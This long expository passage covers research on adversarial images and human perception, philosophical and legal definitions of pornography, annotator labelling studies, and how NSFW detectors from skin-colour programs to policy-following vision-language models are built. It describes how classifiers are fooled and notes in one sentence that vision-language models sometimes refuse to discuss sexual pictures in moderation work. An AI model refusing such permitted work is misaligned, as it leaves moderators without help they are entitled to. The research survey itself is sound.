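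One commenter objected that splitting dumbbell photographs into metal and arm already assumes human concepts. A program might just as well divide them into "hand holding metal handle", "knobs" and "forearm", or into some combination of hundreds of edge detectors. It may need information about what counts as an object, how large objects tend to be, and how one can hide part of another in three-dimensional space to arrive at the human division. Armstrong replied that he chose those two parts to make the example easy to follow, and that his method needs only some difference the program can detect, whatever its categories. The commenter answered that the program will flag the pictures people want flagged only if its range of normal pictures resembles theirs, and that adversarial examples arise where the two ranges differ.

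Armstrong's reply works for the bare arm, which differs from the training photographs by almost any measure, but not for the panda, where the question is which differences matter to people.

### What people see in 63 milliseconds

People may also give a different answer when they see an image only briefly. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 participants. Each photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

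*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* explains the reasoning behind such displays. For roughly the first fifth of a second, signals in the human visual system probably travel mostly in one direction, as they do in the networks used for comparison. After that, later stages also send signals back to earlier ones. The random patterns help cut this feedback short.

Nobody can calculate a gradient through a human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on perturbations transferring from neural networks to people. They blurred the networks' input towards the edges, as the eye does, and made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once. Pixel values changed by 32 steps on the 0–255 scale, which is easy to see but generally not enough to make someone mistake a cat for a dog when they have time to look.

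In the cat and dog task, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on ordinary ones. Any strong static makes a picture harder to read, so the researchers also tested the same perturbations upside down, a change that left them almost never able to alter a network's answer. Twenty-two of the 35 participants did worse with the perturbation upright than upside down. In the most telling test, neither option was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of pictures, they chose the class the perturbation targeted more often than chance, which poor image quality cannot explain. This bias was statistically reliable among the quicker answers but not among the slowest third.

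*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) opens with what appears to be the same experiment, since the number of participants matches for each task. It reports error rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down control.

The follow-up without a time limit is more informative. Fifty other people sorted the cats and dogs and got 13.5% wrong with the perturbation, compared with 8.9% for the control, so having time did not remove the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that such strong perturbations may just hide useful parts of the picture. The 2018 evidence about unhurried viewers was thin, consisting of an emailed survey of 13 participants and an invitation to readers to look at the examples themselves.

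### Two omelettes, one slightly more like a cat

Veerabadran and colleagues also tried much smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 steps, and left the pictures on the screen until people answered. In one version, the researchers showed participants two copies of the same photograph, of an omelette for example, and asked which looked more like a cat. They had perturbed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck".

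Although the question is close to nonsense, people's answers matched the networks' choice more often than chance in all three versions, each with about 390 participants. In the two-target version, with changes of only 2 steps, participants chose the same copy as the networks 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the perturbations. Larger perturbations had a stronger effect, but even at 16 steps people made relatively few errors when they had to name a single altered picture.

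So people respond to some of the same faint patterns as networks do, but give them far less weight. When asked which picture looked more like the target, participants clearly favored pictures perturbed using a transformer-style network over those perturbed using a convolutional one. The transformer-style network relied somewhat more on shape, and its perturbations more often followed the edges in the photograph.

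Veerabadran and colleagues offer several reasons why adversarial changes influence people much less than neural networks. Human vision develops in a richer environment than a collection of photographs, has many uses besides naming things, and represents objects in three dimensions. The brain also has feedback connections that common networks lack. For each reason, they cite work in which networks became more robust when made more like human vision in that respect, but their own experiments did not test which reason matters most.

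### Looking like a bagel without being one

A person can see why a classifier gave an answer and still reject it. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as objects with high confidence, such as a round golden blob labelled "bagel". For each pattern, participants picked which of two labels they thought the network had given. The other label was drawn at random from the rest of the set. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

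In a harder version, participants chose from all 48 labels for every picture. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict, and 90% did when asked simply "What is this?"

These percentages count the people who agreed with the machine, but Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) showed in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that matching it on two of 48 pictures was enough to be counted. By the same method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing. The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 people in the two versions matched it on half of them.

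Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the random alternatives with labels that shared some visible feature with the pattern. A glowing orange curve, which the network had labelled "volcano" with more than 99% confidence from a thousand options, now came with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other choices. Agreement with the network fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People could tell that the pattern resembled something orange and curved, but not which orange, curved object the network had chosen. When the team generated its own pictures resembling television static, agreement was no better than chance.

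Despite this criticism, Zhou and Firestone's most useful idea still holds: people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. An ordinary classifier has a single set of scores for both judgements, so it labels the blob a bagel. When people look again, they may partly be drawing this distinction.

### When people see the wrong animal too

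Perturbations made with robust networks affect people much more than those discussed so far, which came mostly from ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people recruited online pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab. With the strongest perturbations in the main tests, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When perturbations were designed to suggest a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Equally large perturbations made with an ordinary network had almost no effect.

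The strongest of these changes were large enough to move every pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255 if spread evenly over the picture. But random changes of the same overall size do not alter people's answers, and the perturbed picture was still much closer to its original than two photographs typically are to each other.

These people may well have been right. If a perturbed dog looks like a frog to nearly everyone, the picture may have become a picture of a frog. Bartoldson and colleagues met this problem in the standard robustness test. Three members of their team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the team's best network. They judged 727 of them invalid because too few of the four could recognise the original object. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the human viewers gave the same wrong answer as the network. That answer counts as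 an error in the test, although it is correct by the standard of what people see. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three team members are a small and not very neutral group of judges, but the basic problem would remain with a better group.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that people were much better at recognising pictures designed to activate a robust network as strongly as possible than those designed for a standard network. But when the researchers varied pictures without changing the robust network's response, people and other networks could not always recognise the results.

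### How much does looking longer explain?

*Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* found that people with more time recognised objects more accurately in pictures with altered colours, blur or added noise. Elsayed and colleagues thought that feedback in the brain might explain why unhurried viewers resisted their perturbations. They also suggested that unhurried viewers may be just as easy to fool, but by different perturbations, which nobody can find using networks without such feedback.

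Other results suggest that viewing time is not the main difference between people and classifiers. Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations worked about equally well at every viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* compared people's errors at several viewing times with those of ten networks. If a brief look made people classify pictures as networks do, their errors should have most resembled the networks' at the shortest viewing times, but they did not. After 17 milliseconds, people already agreed with one another about which ordinary photographs were difficult. That study did not use adversarial examples, but it tested the role of viewing time more directly than the other studies did.

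The panda fits the time explanation worst of all. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anybody could find the gibbon, even with "gibbon" as one of two choices, because of the limits of human eyesight. If they are right, people have no wrong first impression to correct, because they see a panda from the start. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the general explanation, since networks are also fooled by changes of colour or pose that people notice but ignore.

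There is even less evidence about repeated looking. None of these experiments asked people to give an answer, look again and revise it. Reznik and colleagues showed each participant 30 pictures twice, but used the repeats to screen out careless participants.

Background knowledge is plausibly part of why people reject the classifier's answer, but the experiments hardly test it. A person knows that a layer of static doesn't turn a panda into a gibbon, and that an arm by itself isn't a dumbbell. The closest test is an exercise in which Zhou and Firestone's participants matched labels to pictures of television static. They improved with practice over eight trials, but they were learning about the classifier's errors rather than about the objects in the labels.

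## What "not safe for work" is taken to mean by law, philosophers and raters

Given time, nearly everyone who looks at the altered panda sees a panda, so "gibbon" is plainly wrong. A label of "not safe for work" is harder to check because the phrase has no settled definition. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about two older words whose meanings largely overlap with it, "pornography" and "obscenity". Some of their definitions depend on what a picture shows, while others depend on the effect its maker intended, the response it induces, or how people use it.

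### The same photograph in two magazines

The philosopher Michael Rea begins *What Is Pornography?* (2001) with a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe. It first appeared in a calendar in the late 1940s, when people considered it pornographic and two US states banned it. *Life* magazine reprinted it in October 1996. Rea expects most people to agree that the picture would have been pornographic in *Hustler*, a sex magazine, but he doubts that it was pornographic in *Life*. A classifier that receives only the photograph has to give it the same score in both magazines.

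What a picture shows therefore can't be the whole definition. A plastic surgeon's portfolio may contain the same kind of picture as *Hustler*, and a lawyer may show pornography to a court as evidence. Rea also argues that pornography need not show anything sexual. He imagines an island where people find shoes so arousing that they use magazines full of shoe photographs as people elsewhere use *Penthouse*. He counts these magazines as pornography, although a detector trained to find naked bodies would not flag them.

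Another approach defines pornography by its intended effect, as sexual material made to arouse. Rea gives two counterexamples. In the first, a businessman lets a computer work out the most profitable product to sell on a remote island. The computer starts publishing a magazine much like *Penthouse*, which the businessman never looks at. He is in the pornography business even though nobody meant to arouse anyone. In the second, a woman has an explicit photograph taken to arouse her husband, and Rea thinks it would be unreasonable to call her a pornographer.

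Definitions based on the response that material induces, whether arousal or offence, also have problems. Rea mentions the old joke that generations of American boys used the Sears catalogue and *National Geographic* for arousal, but neither is pornographic. If pornography were whatever sexual material offends decent people, a government could abolish it by re-educating everyone who took offence. Explicit advertisements for vibrators in a children's magazine would offend most people, but few would call them pornography.

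Some feminist definitions depend on harm to women, regardless of what the viewer feels. Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin defined pornography as the "graphic sexually explicit subordination of women through pictures or words". Alliston's essay *Pornography* explains that the law they drafted was designed to let people sue for damages after a crime, without banning any publication. A US appeals court judge struck down the Indianapolis version in 1985. Rea objects that it is unclear whether a typical *Penthouse* photograph of one woman posing alone subordinates anybody. An annotator using this definition would have to decide whether it does before labeling the photograph.

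### Defining pornography by its use

In his *Confessions*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau referred to "those books that one reads with one hand", which Alliston cites as an early description of pornography by its use. Rea's own definition also starts from use. He says that a person uses something as pornography when all of the following are true:

- It communicates something, as a picture, a text or a performance does.
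- The person wants its content to arouse or gratify them sexually.
- They are not looking at it because they think it is meant to bring them closer to the person shown.
- If they stopped wanting arousal from it, they would have little desire to look at it.

On this account, something is pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will use it in this way. The definition applies to each copy separately, so the Monroe calendar can be pornography while the page in *Life* is not. The businessman's magazine counts, whatever he intended, because its readers' behaviour is predictable. The wife's photograph normally doesn't count, because her husband looks at it partly as an exchange between them.

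Rea accepts some odd results. If a trader shipped ordinary American shoe catalogues to the island, they would not be pornography even if every buyer used them for arousal, because the publisher produced them for somebody else. This makes his definition awkward for a website, which has to deal with its actual visitors. He also accepts that some cases have no clear answer. *Showgirls*, a 1995 film with an adults-only rating for nudity and sexuality, ran in ordinary cinemas, and its advertising presented it as more than a sex film. One would need to know more about why people went to see it to classify it.

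The best objection to Rea's definition is to its last condition. Maes points out in *Who Says Pornography Can't Be Art?* that this condition excludes any material with enough artistic or educational value to hold an audience without the sexual interest. An explicit, arousing film wouldn't be pornography if it were so well made that most viewers would want to watch it even if it didn't arouse them. Rea has a partial answer, because his test is about the audience's motives rather than the work's quality. He counts *Story of O*, a novel with acknowledged literary merit, as pornography because he thinks it reasonable to believe that most of its intended readers want arousal from it. But the objection stands, because his definition would still exclude the well-made film.

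Maes prefers to combine intention with content. He starts from a definition by a British committee that the philosopher Bernard Williams chaired in the 1970s, under which a pornographic work is meant to arouse and contains explicit sexual material. That is too broad, because it would include a novel with an arousing but non-explicit love scene and an explicit scene at a gynaecologist's office that isn't meant to arouse. Maes therefore also requires that the work aim to arouse by directing attention to its explicit content. He would call non-explicit fetish pictures erotic instead of pornographic, as people do with lingerie photographs. Of the definitions here, his is the easiest to approximate with a detector because explicit content is a necessary condition, though the detector would still have to infer the intention.

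### Can a picture be both pornography and art?

Many philosophers and art historians have held that nothing can be both. Maes sorts their reasons into four groups and offers counterexamples to each:

- **Content.** Roger Scruton argued that erotic art draws the viewer to the face, as in Titian's *Venus of Urbino*, where pornography concentrates on the sexual organs. Titian also painted women as objects on display, for example in *Danaë and the Shower of Gold*.
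- **Morality.** Critics say that pornography exploits or objectifies people. Some great art does so as well, and Maes finds none of these faults in *Dirty Diaries*, a collection of Swedish feminist pornographic shorts.
- **Artistic quality.** Pornography is supposed to be formulaic. So are Gothic cathedrals and Westerns such as *High Noon*.
- **Response.** Kenneth Clark, an art historian, thought that art calls for contemplation and loses its character when it becomes an incentive to action. That would rule out many religious paintings, and a ban on arousal would rule out *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

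Christy Mag Uidhir's argument is harder to answer with examples. He says that a work of art that aims to arouse succeeds only if it does so in a particular manner, while pornography succeeds however it arouses people. Since one purpose cannot both require a particular manner and not require it, he concludes that nothing is both art and pornography.

Maes replies with two ball games. In one, a player wins by throwing the ball through all the hoops. In the other, the player must also send it through them in an order announced beforehand. Someone playing both games can win both with a single throw. A film-maker could likewise aim both to arouse an audience and to do so in a way that teaches them something about their own desires. Mag Uidhir has shown that art and pornography succeed in different ways, but a single work can succeed in both.

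If Maes is right, "art" and "pornography" should not be competing labels. Softmax would make them compete, so an explicit painting could get a low "pornography" score merely because it is obviously a painting.

### The wording of laws and platform rules

In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography and wrote, "I know it when I see it." He didn't specify any feature of the picture or feeling in the viewer. Alliston complains that this lets whoever has the authority to look decide, but she notes that Stewart assumed other people would recognise the same thing, an assumption that can be tested.

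The Supreme Court set out a fuller standard for obscenity in *Miller v. California* (1973). As Maes summarises it, to be obscene a work must appeal to "prurient interest" (roughly, an unhealthy interest in sex), depict sexual conduct in an offensive way, and lack serious value. An earlier version required material to be "utterly without redeeming social value". Maes criticises the *Miller* test for treating the pornographic and the obscene as the same thing, since many obscene things have nothing to do with sex.

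Britain's Online Safety Act defines pornography by its purpose. Under the definition quoted in Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025), a letter from the UK communications regulator, content is pornographic if its nature makes it reasonable to assume that someone produced it "solely or principally for the purpose of sexual arousal". Since 25 July 2025, services under the Act that allow such content have had to use "highly effective age assurance" to keep out under-18s, according to another letter from Ofcom (2025).

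The campaign site Melon Farmers quotes a British possession offence that starts with nearly the same purpose clause and adds two conditions. The image must explicitly and realistically portray one person strangling or suffocating another, and a reasonable person looking at it must think that the people are real.

The table separates these rules into clauses and sets them beside Google Cloud's label definitions and Meta's exceptions for nudity.

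| Rule | Clause | What the clause depends on |
|---|---|---|
| *Miller* test | An average person, by community standards, finds that the work appeals to prurient interest | Induced response, in an imagined viewer |
| *Miller* test | It shows sexual conduct that state law specifies | Depicted content |
| *Miller* test | It does so in a "patently offensive" way | Induced response |
| *Miller* test | As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value | The worth of the whole work |
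| Online Safety Act | Arousal was, on a reasonable assumption, the sole or main purpose | Intended effect, inferred from the content |
| Offence quoted by Melon Farmers | One person strangles or suffocates another | Depicted content |
| Offence quoted by Melon Farmers | A reasonable person would think that the people are real | What a viewer would believe |
| Google Cloud, "adult" | Nudity, pornography or sexual activity | Mostly depicted content |
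| Google Cloud, "racy" | Skimpy or sheer clothing | Depicted content |
| Google Cloud, "racy" | "Lewd or provocative poses" | Depicted content and an expected response |
| Meta, nudity exceptions | People clearly share the image for protest, education or medicine | The purpose of the person posting |

Britain's Online Safety Act concerns the purpose of producing a picture, while Meta's exceptions concern the purpose of posting it. A medical photograph reposted as a sexual joke might therefore pass the British test but fail Meta's.

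Under the "reasonable to assume" wording, British regulators do not have to find out what a producer was thinking. The magazine in Rea's computer story would probably count as pornographic under the Act, even though no person meant it to arouse. The case is no longer far-fetched, because the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) expressly covers pornographic content that a provider publishes using an algorithm. The Monroe photograph is harder to classify. It should get the same answer in *Life* and *Hustler* if the "nature" of the content means the picture alone, but not necessarily if it includes the surrounding magazine.

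### Fifty pictures and 26 features

The psychologist Taylor Kohut (2014), in *An Empirical Investigation Of The Concept Of "Pornography"*, tested whether people know pornography when they see it. He found 14 elements in academics' definitions of pornography, while the students he asked mostly described it as the depiction of sexual behaviour and nudity.

He then randomly selected 50 images, ranging from clothed models to explicit sex, from a large collection he had downloaded from one popular pornography site. He divided them into two sets of 25. Each of 138 students at a Canadian university rated one set for how pornographic, unpleasant and sexually stimulating the images were. To measure agreement, Kohut correlated each student's pornography ratings with those of every other student who saw the same set. A correlation of 1 would mean that two students' ratings rose and fell together perfectly.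 The typical student's average was 0.70 for one set and 0.81 for the other. A few students agreed with hardly anyone, but the results mostly supported Stewart's assumption.

To find out what the ratings depended on, Kohut asked 287 students to look at ten images each and list what was in them. For each image, he used lists from 40 students, with equal numbers of men and women and of people with more and less experience of pornography. Two judges removed anything not clearly in the picture, along with pure reactions such as "gross". Kohut kept the features that all four groups had mentioned for an image and merged duplicates, which left 83 features.

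Each feature's weight was the number of images that contained it, and each image's score was the sum of its features' weights. These scores explained only about 35% of the variance in the images' average pornography ratings, because hands and mouths, which appear in nearly every picture of a person, had some of the highest weights. Kohut therefore compared the two images that students had rated most pornographic with the two they had rated least pornographic, and kept only the 26 features present in the first pair and absent from the second. Most were naked body parts or sexual acts, but the list also included leather, high heels and tattoos. Scores based on these 26 features explained 72% of the variance.

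The features were chosen by looking at the ratings, which could have made the results look better than they should. A second study, with 25 new images and 75 other students, is therefore a better test. Twenty-four of the 26 features appeared in the new images and, with the weights from the first study, explained 69% of the variance in the ratings.

This is the most direct evidence that depicted content is a good proxy for what people call pornographic. But every image came from a pornography site, and the students, who were 19 on average, saw them without captions or surroundings. The study included no medical photographs or museum paintings, so it could not separate the effect of showing a body from the effect of the reason for showing it. Kohut takes his results as evidence against the view that pornography depends on context, but he kept the context the same throughout, so he could not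 have detected an effect like the one in Rea's Monroe example.

Random disagreement probably explains little of the remaining 28–31%. When Kohut averaged the ratings separately for men and women with more and less experience, the groups' averages correlated at 0.94 or higher. The crude scoring is a likelier cause. A weight reflects how common a feature is, not how strongly it affects a judgement, so nudity counted 32 and one explicit sexual act only 2. The score also leaves out how prominent a feature is and how the people in the picture relate to one another.

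Some of the rest may come from viewers' responses. In the first set of ratings, average scores for unpleasantness and sexual stimulation together explained 92% of the variance in pornography judgements for one set of images and 95% for the other. That is more than the 26 features explained, but the comparison is unfair because the same students reported their feelings and made the judgements in one sitting.

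An image's pornography rating does little to show which feeling it produced. Images rated more pornographic tended to be either unpleasant or arousing, seldom both. Kohut describes two pictures of the same sexual act, one showing a couple alone and the other including two more men waiting. Students rated them about equally pornographic, but found the second more unpleasant and less arousing. Women and people with less experience of pornography also found the images more unpleasant overall, but did not rate them more pornographic.

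The instructions may have helped students keep the two judgements apart. Kohut told them that deciding whether an image is pornographic has nothing to do with liking it, just as someone can prefer a purplish red and still know it isn't a true red. In the 1970s, Donn Byrne and colleagues told participants that pornography was "obscene or licentious, foul, disgusting, or offensive", and found that people who disliked sexual images called more of them pornographic. Kohut suspects that the instructions produced much of the difference between the two studies' results.

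### When annotators call red paint violent

Annotators who label images for AI developers usually have little chance to explain their ratings. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, let them add comments. The researchers recruited 637 people, balanced by gender, age group and ethnicity, and showed each about 50 AI-generated images with their prompts. The 1,000 prompt-image pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of prompts that people wrote to make image generators produce harmful pictures. Annotators rated how harmful each image was to themselves and to others, and ticked reasons such as "violent", "sexual" or "stereotype". They left 5,372 comments, although a third of the annotators wrote none.

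Fear was the emotion mentioned most often in the comments, at 233 times, compared with 62 for sadness and 13 for explicit mentions of disgust. That is about one mention of fear for every 23 comments, so most people did not describe being frightened. Nearly half of the mentions concerned violent images. The second-largest share concerned images that annotators had marked as not harmful, so the harm labels alone would not have shown those reactions.

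One image came from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". Annotators ticked "violent" 28 times and "not harmful" four times. One comment described a man covered in blood, so that annotator may have misread the picture. Others knew from the prompt that it was meant to be paint, but wrote that people who hadn't seen the prompt would take it for blood. They were using "violent" to predict how other viewers would see the picture, but the label in the data is the same in both cases.

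The generated images also showed no real scene that could be checked. A photographer could say whether the red liquid was paint, but for a generated image the only evidence beyond the pixels is the prompt. Annotators often judged the prompt too, despite instructions to concentrate on the image. Some called a picture harmless and its prompt racist. A classifier trained on the images alone would not receive the text that influenced some of its labels.

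Image quality also affected the ratings, although the instructions did not mention it. Annotators called distorted faces disturbing, and one took a distortion as a sign that the person was in pain, but another called a different distorted face harmless. When an image showed nudity, annotators tended to note that rather than other concerns such as stereotypes or violence. Wang and colleagues suggest that nudity is easier to identify. If so, an annotator may have seen violence in a nude image without tagging it as "violent".

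On a scale from 0 to 4, every demographic group rated harm to others higher than harm to themselves. Men's ratings averaged 1.13 for others and 0.77 for themselves, and women's averaged 1.21 and 0.98. The gap was 0.34 among White annotators and 0.14 among Black annotators. Women's gap hardly changed when the researchers left out 350 sexual or gender-related pairs, so seeing women in the pictures does not explain why it was smaller than men's. The task did not specify who the "others" were, so annotators may have imagined different people.

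Wang and colleagues asked about harm, which invites people to think about how they and others respond to a picture. A question such as "is there blood in this picture?" might keep more of that response out of the answers. The tags "violent" and "sexual" look like descriptions of content, but a developer who reused them that way would train a detector on a mixture of what annotators saw, what they felt and what they expected others to feel. Analyzing the tags alone could not separate the three.

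The responses of Kohut's students suggest that people can judge content separately from their feelings when instructed to. Wang and colleagues recommend separate questions about harm to oneself, harm to others and image distortion. An annotator could then record that the picture of the sleeping man shows red liquid, probably paint, and that it would alarm many viewers. If the only tag is "violent", a detector learns to treat the paint as violence. Flagging the picture helps an owner who wants to spare people a shock, but it is a false positive for one who wants to find pictures of injuries.

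## How NSFW detectors decide what a picture shows

The tags that Wang and colleagues collected from annotators could train a modern detector. The earliest detectors instead used programmers' own written descriptions of what a naked body looks like in a picture.

### Skin, limbs and apple pies

In *Categorization of Images*, a talk at a US National Academies workshop, Forsyth (2002) described a nudity detector he had written with a colleague. The program first marks every skin-coloured region in a colour picture, which works across racial groups if the programmer corrects for brightness. It then searches these regions for long, thin pieces that might be an arm, a leg or a torso. Bodies bend only in certain ways, so the position of one limb limits where the next can be. If enough pieces fit together, the program reports a person without clothes.

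The image recognition company Clarifai looks back at this approach in a blog post, *What convolutional neural networks look at when they look at nudity*. It cites "Finding Naked People", a mid-1990s paper whose program caught 52% of the naked people, with 60% of the flagged pictures flagged correctly. Forsyth said his program caught about 40% of pictures from adult websites. It often mistook pies for torsos, and it was slightly better at finding puddings than naked people because an apple tart looks like skin arranged in strips. It also flagged deserts, cabins, salads and fruit.

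Another program skipped the search for limbs and flagged any picture with a large enough patch of skin. Forsyth reports that it caught about 70% of pornographic pictures at a setting that wrongly flagged 4% of other pictures, and about 90% at one that wrongly flagged 8%. It could not distinguish a person in a small swimsuit from a naked one, or a dog's skin from a person's. Forsyth was not sure that its developers had tested it on as many pictures of skin-colored subjects, such as puddings and deserts, as he had used in his own tests.

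*Large Scale Image-Based Adult-Content Filtering* (Rowley, Jing and Baluja, 2006) describes a system that Google was using in its search engine. It ran a face detector on each picture, computed summary features, and passed the results to a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes from labelled examples. Detecting faces presumably helps the system avoid mistaking a close-up portrait, which is mostly skin, for adult content. Engineers still chose the features, but the system now learned how to combine them from examples.

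Forsyth expected programs to get better at telling whether a picture might contain naked people. He saw no hope that a program would detect prurient intent, and he doubted that "hard-core" and "soft-core" meant anything definite enough to detect.

### Networks that find their own features

A convolutional network moves small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. A filter in the first layer produces a high number wherever the picture contains a particular simple pattern, such as an edge. Filters in later layers combine these numbers and respond to larger patterns, and the last layer computes a score for each label. Training sets all the weights, so nobody has to give the network a description of a limb. Yahoo's Open NSFW, released in 2016, is a well-known example that returns a single score between 0 and 1.

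Since nobody chose the features, researchers have to identify them afterwards. Clarifai examined an early version of its detector by feeding it small crops of a photograph and colouring each region by its average score. Crops full of skin scored high. A second method traced the network's calculations backwards to the pixels, to show what would make the network rate a picture as more pornographic. The network had learned to treat red lips and navels as signs of pornography.

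The likely cause was a shortage of harmless training pictures with red lips and navels. The company's test set of 428,271 pictures had the same shortage, so error rates on it would never have exposed the problem. The remedy was to change the training data, since the detector had no explicit rule about lips to delete.

Detectors also differ in what they return. According to Qu, Shen and colleagues in *UnsafeBench* (2024), the free tool NudeNet has one part that locates exposed body parts and another that classifies the whole picture. Falconsai's detector chooses between "nsfw" and "normal", and its developers trained it on about 80,000 images, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026). Freepik's detector has four levels, from "neutral" to "high". *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that Freepik's detector learned from 100,000 images that software had labeled. The Falconsai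 and Freepik detectors both use a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others.

A detector with two labels draws a sharp line between safe and explicit pictures, but the pictures vary gradually. *MONET* (2026) used three NSFW detectors to clean a dataset for training image generators. When it arranged pictures by the scores of two of these detectors, the content changed gradually from clearly safe to explicit. It adjusted one detector's threshold by hand and adopted the other's from that detector's developers.

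### Comparing a picture with words

Many detectors are built on CLIP, the model behind the most easily fooled network in the seed experiments. CLIP contains two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Training on 400 million pictures with accompanying text adjusted both networks so that a picture and its text got similar embeddings. The embedding of a beach photograph is therefore close to the embedding of the words "a beach".

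Detectors usually measure closeness by cosine similarity. For an image embedding a and a text embedding b, this is

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Take invented embeddings with only three numbers each. A picture has (2, 1, 2), the word "nude" has (1, 2, 2) and the word "landscape" has (2, −2, 1). Each has length 3. The similarity between the picture and "nude" is (2 + 2 + 4) / 9, or 0.89, and between the picture and "landscape" it is (4 − 2 + 2) / 9, or 0.44. Real embeddings are much longer. The version of CLIP that Qu and colleagues used for their own classifiers produces 768 numbers.

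The filter built into Stable Diffusion compares each picture with 20 concepts, such as "nude" and "sex", and blocks it if its similarity to any of them exceeds a preset threshold. This method needs no collection of labelled pornography, but it depends on what people wrote beside pictures on the web.

Other detectors keep CLIP's image network and learn the final step from labelled pictures. NSFW_Detector adds a small network that turns the embedding into a score for sexual content. MultiHeaded adds five linear classifiers, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political pictures. Its developers trained them on only 800 AI-generated images. Q16 compares each picture with two text embeddings. These came from sentences calling the image positive or negative, and training adjusted the embeddings to best separate pictures that people had rated morally good from those rated morally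 bad.

### From a policy to a list of visible features

A company that filters pictures usually starts with a written policy, which someone has to translate into things a detector can find. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, the documentation for a commercial detector, gives an example. The detector has many "heads", each of which scores a picture on a separate question. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, count 54 heads and 128 classes, 59 of which concern sexual content. Because the heads work independently, a picture that scores high for "no sexual activity" may still score high for nudity.

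Hive's main head sorts pictures into three classes. "NSFW" covers genitals, bare buttocks and female nipples, including textbook illustrations of genitalia. "Suggestive" covers underwear, swimwear and shirtless men. Everything else counts as clean, including unclothed mannequins, mating animals, and even frames from pornographic films if they show no nudity or sexual content.

Customers can combine classes to match their own rules. A site that accepts swimwear can exempt pictures that score high for both "suggestive" and "swimwear". A site that wants to keep classical paintings and medical diagrams can use "realistic NSFW", a narrower class that excludes them. But a photograph of a breast examination shows real nudity, so it would apparently count as NSFW under both the broader class and the narrower one. Hive's classes separate out educational pictures only when the picture's style reveals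 that purpose, as a diagram's does.

The social network Bluesky uses fixed rules to convert Hive's scores into its own labels. For instance, a high enough score for sexual activity produces "porn", and one for a corpse produces "graphic-media". Majumdar and colleagues point out that a picture just under a threshold gets no label, even if the violation is plain to a person. But the rules make labeling fast. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Bluesky's 2025 labels, found that "porn" labels arrived after a median of 7.1 seconds, while "rude" labels, which human moderators assign, took a median of 8.4 days.

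All the detectors described so far receive only the picture, so a company that cares about the caption, who posted the picture, its audience or its purpose must assess these separately. Forsyth suggested in 2002 that a filter should consider which page a visitor came from, because most pornographic websites link to one another.

### Giving the detector the policy itself

A vision-language model can take the policy as text, so a company can change the rules by editing a document. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early detector of this type. It takes a picture and a policy with nine categories. For each category, the policy lists what a picture "should not" contain and what it "can" contain, so a site for medical students could move clinical nudity from the first list to the second. The model converts the picture into embeddings, processes them together with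 the policy, and generates a short text that gives a rating (safe or unsafe), a category and a rationale.

To make the model follow the policy, the researchers took pictures that annotators had rated unsafe, rewrote the policy to permit the relevant category, and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model that only recognised nudity or weapons would get these examples wrong.

LlavaGuard's rationales may not describe how the network reached its verdict. To produce the training examples, Helff and colleagues gave a model the correct rating and category and had it write a matching explanation, so LlavaGuard learned to write text that fits a verdict.

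Falconsai's detector has about 85 million weights, according to *KidsNanny* (2026), while the larger LlavaGuard has 7 billion. Later models are smaller than that. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 4 billion weights, trained partly on pictures that a program generated to be difficult. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights that treats moderation as a yes-or-no question about whatever policy the customer supplies.

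Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMODA*, built a procedure around existing models. They had found that ordinary vision-language models overlook small details, misread implied meanings and sometimes refuse to discuss sexual pictures. VMODA first sharpens the picture, enlarges individual regions and extracts any text. A vision-language model then checks the whole picture and the regions against content rules. If it finds no violation, it describes the objects, the scene and the possible implied meaning, and a language model compares these descriptions and the extracted text with the rules. The researchers report accuracy gains of up to 54.3% over earlier methods. They also found inconsistent or disputed labels in public test sets, and the maintainers of two sets have confirmed corrections.

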